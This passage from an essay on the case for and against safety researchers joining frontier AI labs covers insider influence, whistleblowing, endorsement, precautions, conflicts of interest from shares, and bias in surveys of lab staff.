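People inside labs can study stronger models, run larger experiments and talk to the engineers who will use the results. Their findings can also affect real systems sooner. Opponents reply that a lab will apply the same findings to capabilities wherever it can, and that confidentiality rules may stop researchers from sharing an important safety result outside the lab.

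The value of access depends on the research. Someone testing safeguards on an unreleased model has to work at the lab or have its permission, while Kidd thinks most interpretability researchers can use openly available models. Irving once thought most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a company, but he has changed his mind.

#### Influence on colleagues

A commenter on Ellen's essay argued that a company's beliefs are roughly those of its staff, so a lab full of worried people will behave better than one without them. The commenter would even recommend capabilities jobs, because managers can easily dismiss warnings from a safety team but not from an engineer who builds the models.

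The opponents' best evidence comes from OpenAI, where senior safety staff argued for years and then left. Employees as a group clearly had power there, but they used it to support the chief executive. Their threat to resign in 2023 helped bring Altman back after the board tried to remove him. A new recruit would need to persuade hundreds of colleagues whose shares are worth more if the company moves fast, and would have to avoid adopting their views in the meantime.

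#### Early warning

Insiders might also be the first to see that a model had become dangerous, and could tell the public. Ellen asked why nobody had yet done so. The commenter replied that current models were not an existential danger, and that staff would speak up when one was. Ellen thought the companies would be too powerful to restrain by then, and suggested that employees expose present harms, such as the use of illegal training data.

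Other opponents doubt that a new recruit would see the crucial evidence, since labs restrict their most sensitive information to trusted senior staff. A whistleblower can usually act only once, and evidence that looks decisive to an expert may look ambiguous to a politician. These are good reasons not to join a lab mainly to watch it, but weaker reasons for someone already there to leave.

#### Endorsement

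Ellen also objects to judging each job separately. Ellen thinks that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending labs, a whole community would see that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. Another reader suggested that a well-meaning organisation's recommendations improve a lab's reputation, and asked whether having safety-minded people inside the lab justified that.

Carlsmith accepts that his move signals some approval of Anthropic, and he wrote his post partly to show how much. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Few people who see his name on a staff list would guess that he believes this unless they have read the post.

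### Precautions

The most common precaution is to choose a job by its tasks. 80,000 Hours also advises people at labs to keep friends outside the company, speak up about important problems, notice if their role changes, and stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. The 2023 version suggested saving at least six to twelve months' expenses. The review offers no evidence that people who follow this advice are more likely than others to keep their views, or that they leave sooner.

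Its job board shows how hard it is for outsiders to sort jobs by task. Ellen complained that the board included commercial and support roles, and the organisation removed one, a software job on a team handling human data, because it looked more focused on capabilities than when first listed. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the review, defended listing some non-safety roles as career steps. Ellen replied that many people would click through to a vacancy without reading the review, and suggested linking to the review's precautions beside each lab job. The organisation now says the board lists only safety, policy and security roles at the labs.

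Conditions for leaving a lab are hard to set. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there, and said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted. He can check that condition himself, but a condition about danger is vaguer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, said in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post that if he ran an AI company, no single capability threshold would decide whether he paused. In unclear cases he would ask what a pause could achieve, a question a worried employee could debate indefinitely.

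#### Shares in the company

Commenters on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith would accept shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also valued the money, for donations and for himself, and would accept the shares for now. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. He said relatively early employees get a 3 to 1 match on up to half their shares.

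Pledging shares to charity reduces an employee's personal conflict of interest but may increase the total amount at stake. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares, and a delay for safety would cut their value by a fifth. Without a pledge, the delay costs the employee $400,000. With half the shares pledged and matched 3 to 1, it costs the employee $200,000 and the charities $800,000, if the match rises and falls with the share price. An employee who cares a great deal about those charities then has more reason to oppose the delay.

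Carlsmith raises the possibility of paying safety staff the same amount in cash, which would avoid this. If they gave up their shares without replacement pay, he notes, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, which could push researchers with mixed motives toward capabilities work. One commenter saw an advantage in keeping the shares, because colleagues may listen more to someone who recommends caution despite standing to lose money from it.

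#### Programmes and funders

A programme can screen applicants for their motives, as MATS has tried to do, to exclude people who only want a way into a lab. But screening can't identify people whose views will change after three years at one.

Funders could attach terms to grants. Clear terms would have helped in the dispute over Mechanize, where people disagreed about what the donors' money had been for. A ban on later capabilities jobs would be much harder to defend, since it would resemble the non-competes that California refuses to enforce against employees. More modestly, funders could require programmes to record what their alumni do and share the data with an independent analyst. The data would also show whether screening works.

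Individual precautions would be fairly easy to test. An adviser could ask people joining labs to write down what would make them leave, then ask two years later whether it had happened and what they did. Randomly assigning some people to this exercise and others to ordinary advice would show whether the exercise made any difference.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

The people who know most about labs tend to work there, hope to work there or depend on the same donors. 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Karnofsky and discloses that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds MATS. These ties don't show that anyone gave dishonest advice, and the review is more critical of lab jobs than they might suggest.

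Because the first survey was anonymous, respondents could criticise employers and friends, but readers can't check whether the five who often favoured capabilities roles worked at labs. Opponents of the labs also have conflicts of interest. An organisation that campaigns against frontier AI competes with the labs for staff, and would find it awkward to say publicly that the labs were doing good.

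Selection would bias surveys of lab staff even if everyone answered honestly. People who think lab jobs are harmful mostly don't take them, so these surveys will find support whether or not the jobs do good. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab employee has a 90 per cent chance of calling the jobs beneficial if they are, and a 75 per cent chance if they aren't. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the jobs are beneficial should raise that estimate only to about 55 per cent after hearing an employee endorse them, but should lower it to about 29 per cent after hearing an employee call them harmful.

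Ten independent endorsements would raise an undecided person's confidence to about 86 per cent. But endorsements from ten colleagues who socialise together and hold the same shares are not independent, so their combined weight as evidence is closer to that of one endorsement than ten.

Statements that go against the speaker's own interest, such as Irving's remark that safety work inside labs speeds up AI, deserve more weight than general approval from people in the same position. Experts can also supply arguments and facts that outsiders would miss, and readers can check these regardless of who offers them. A better survey would record each respondent's employer, funding and shares, and publish the answers by group without names. It would also cover the same people before they join a lab and after they leave.
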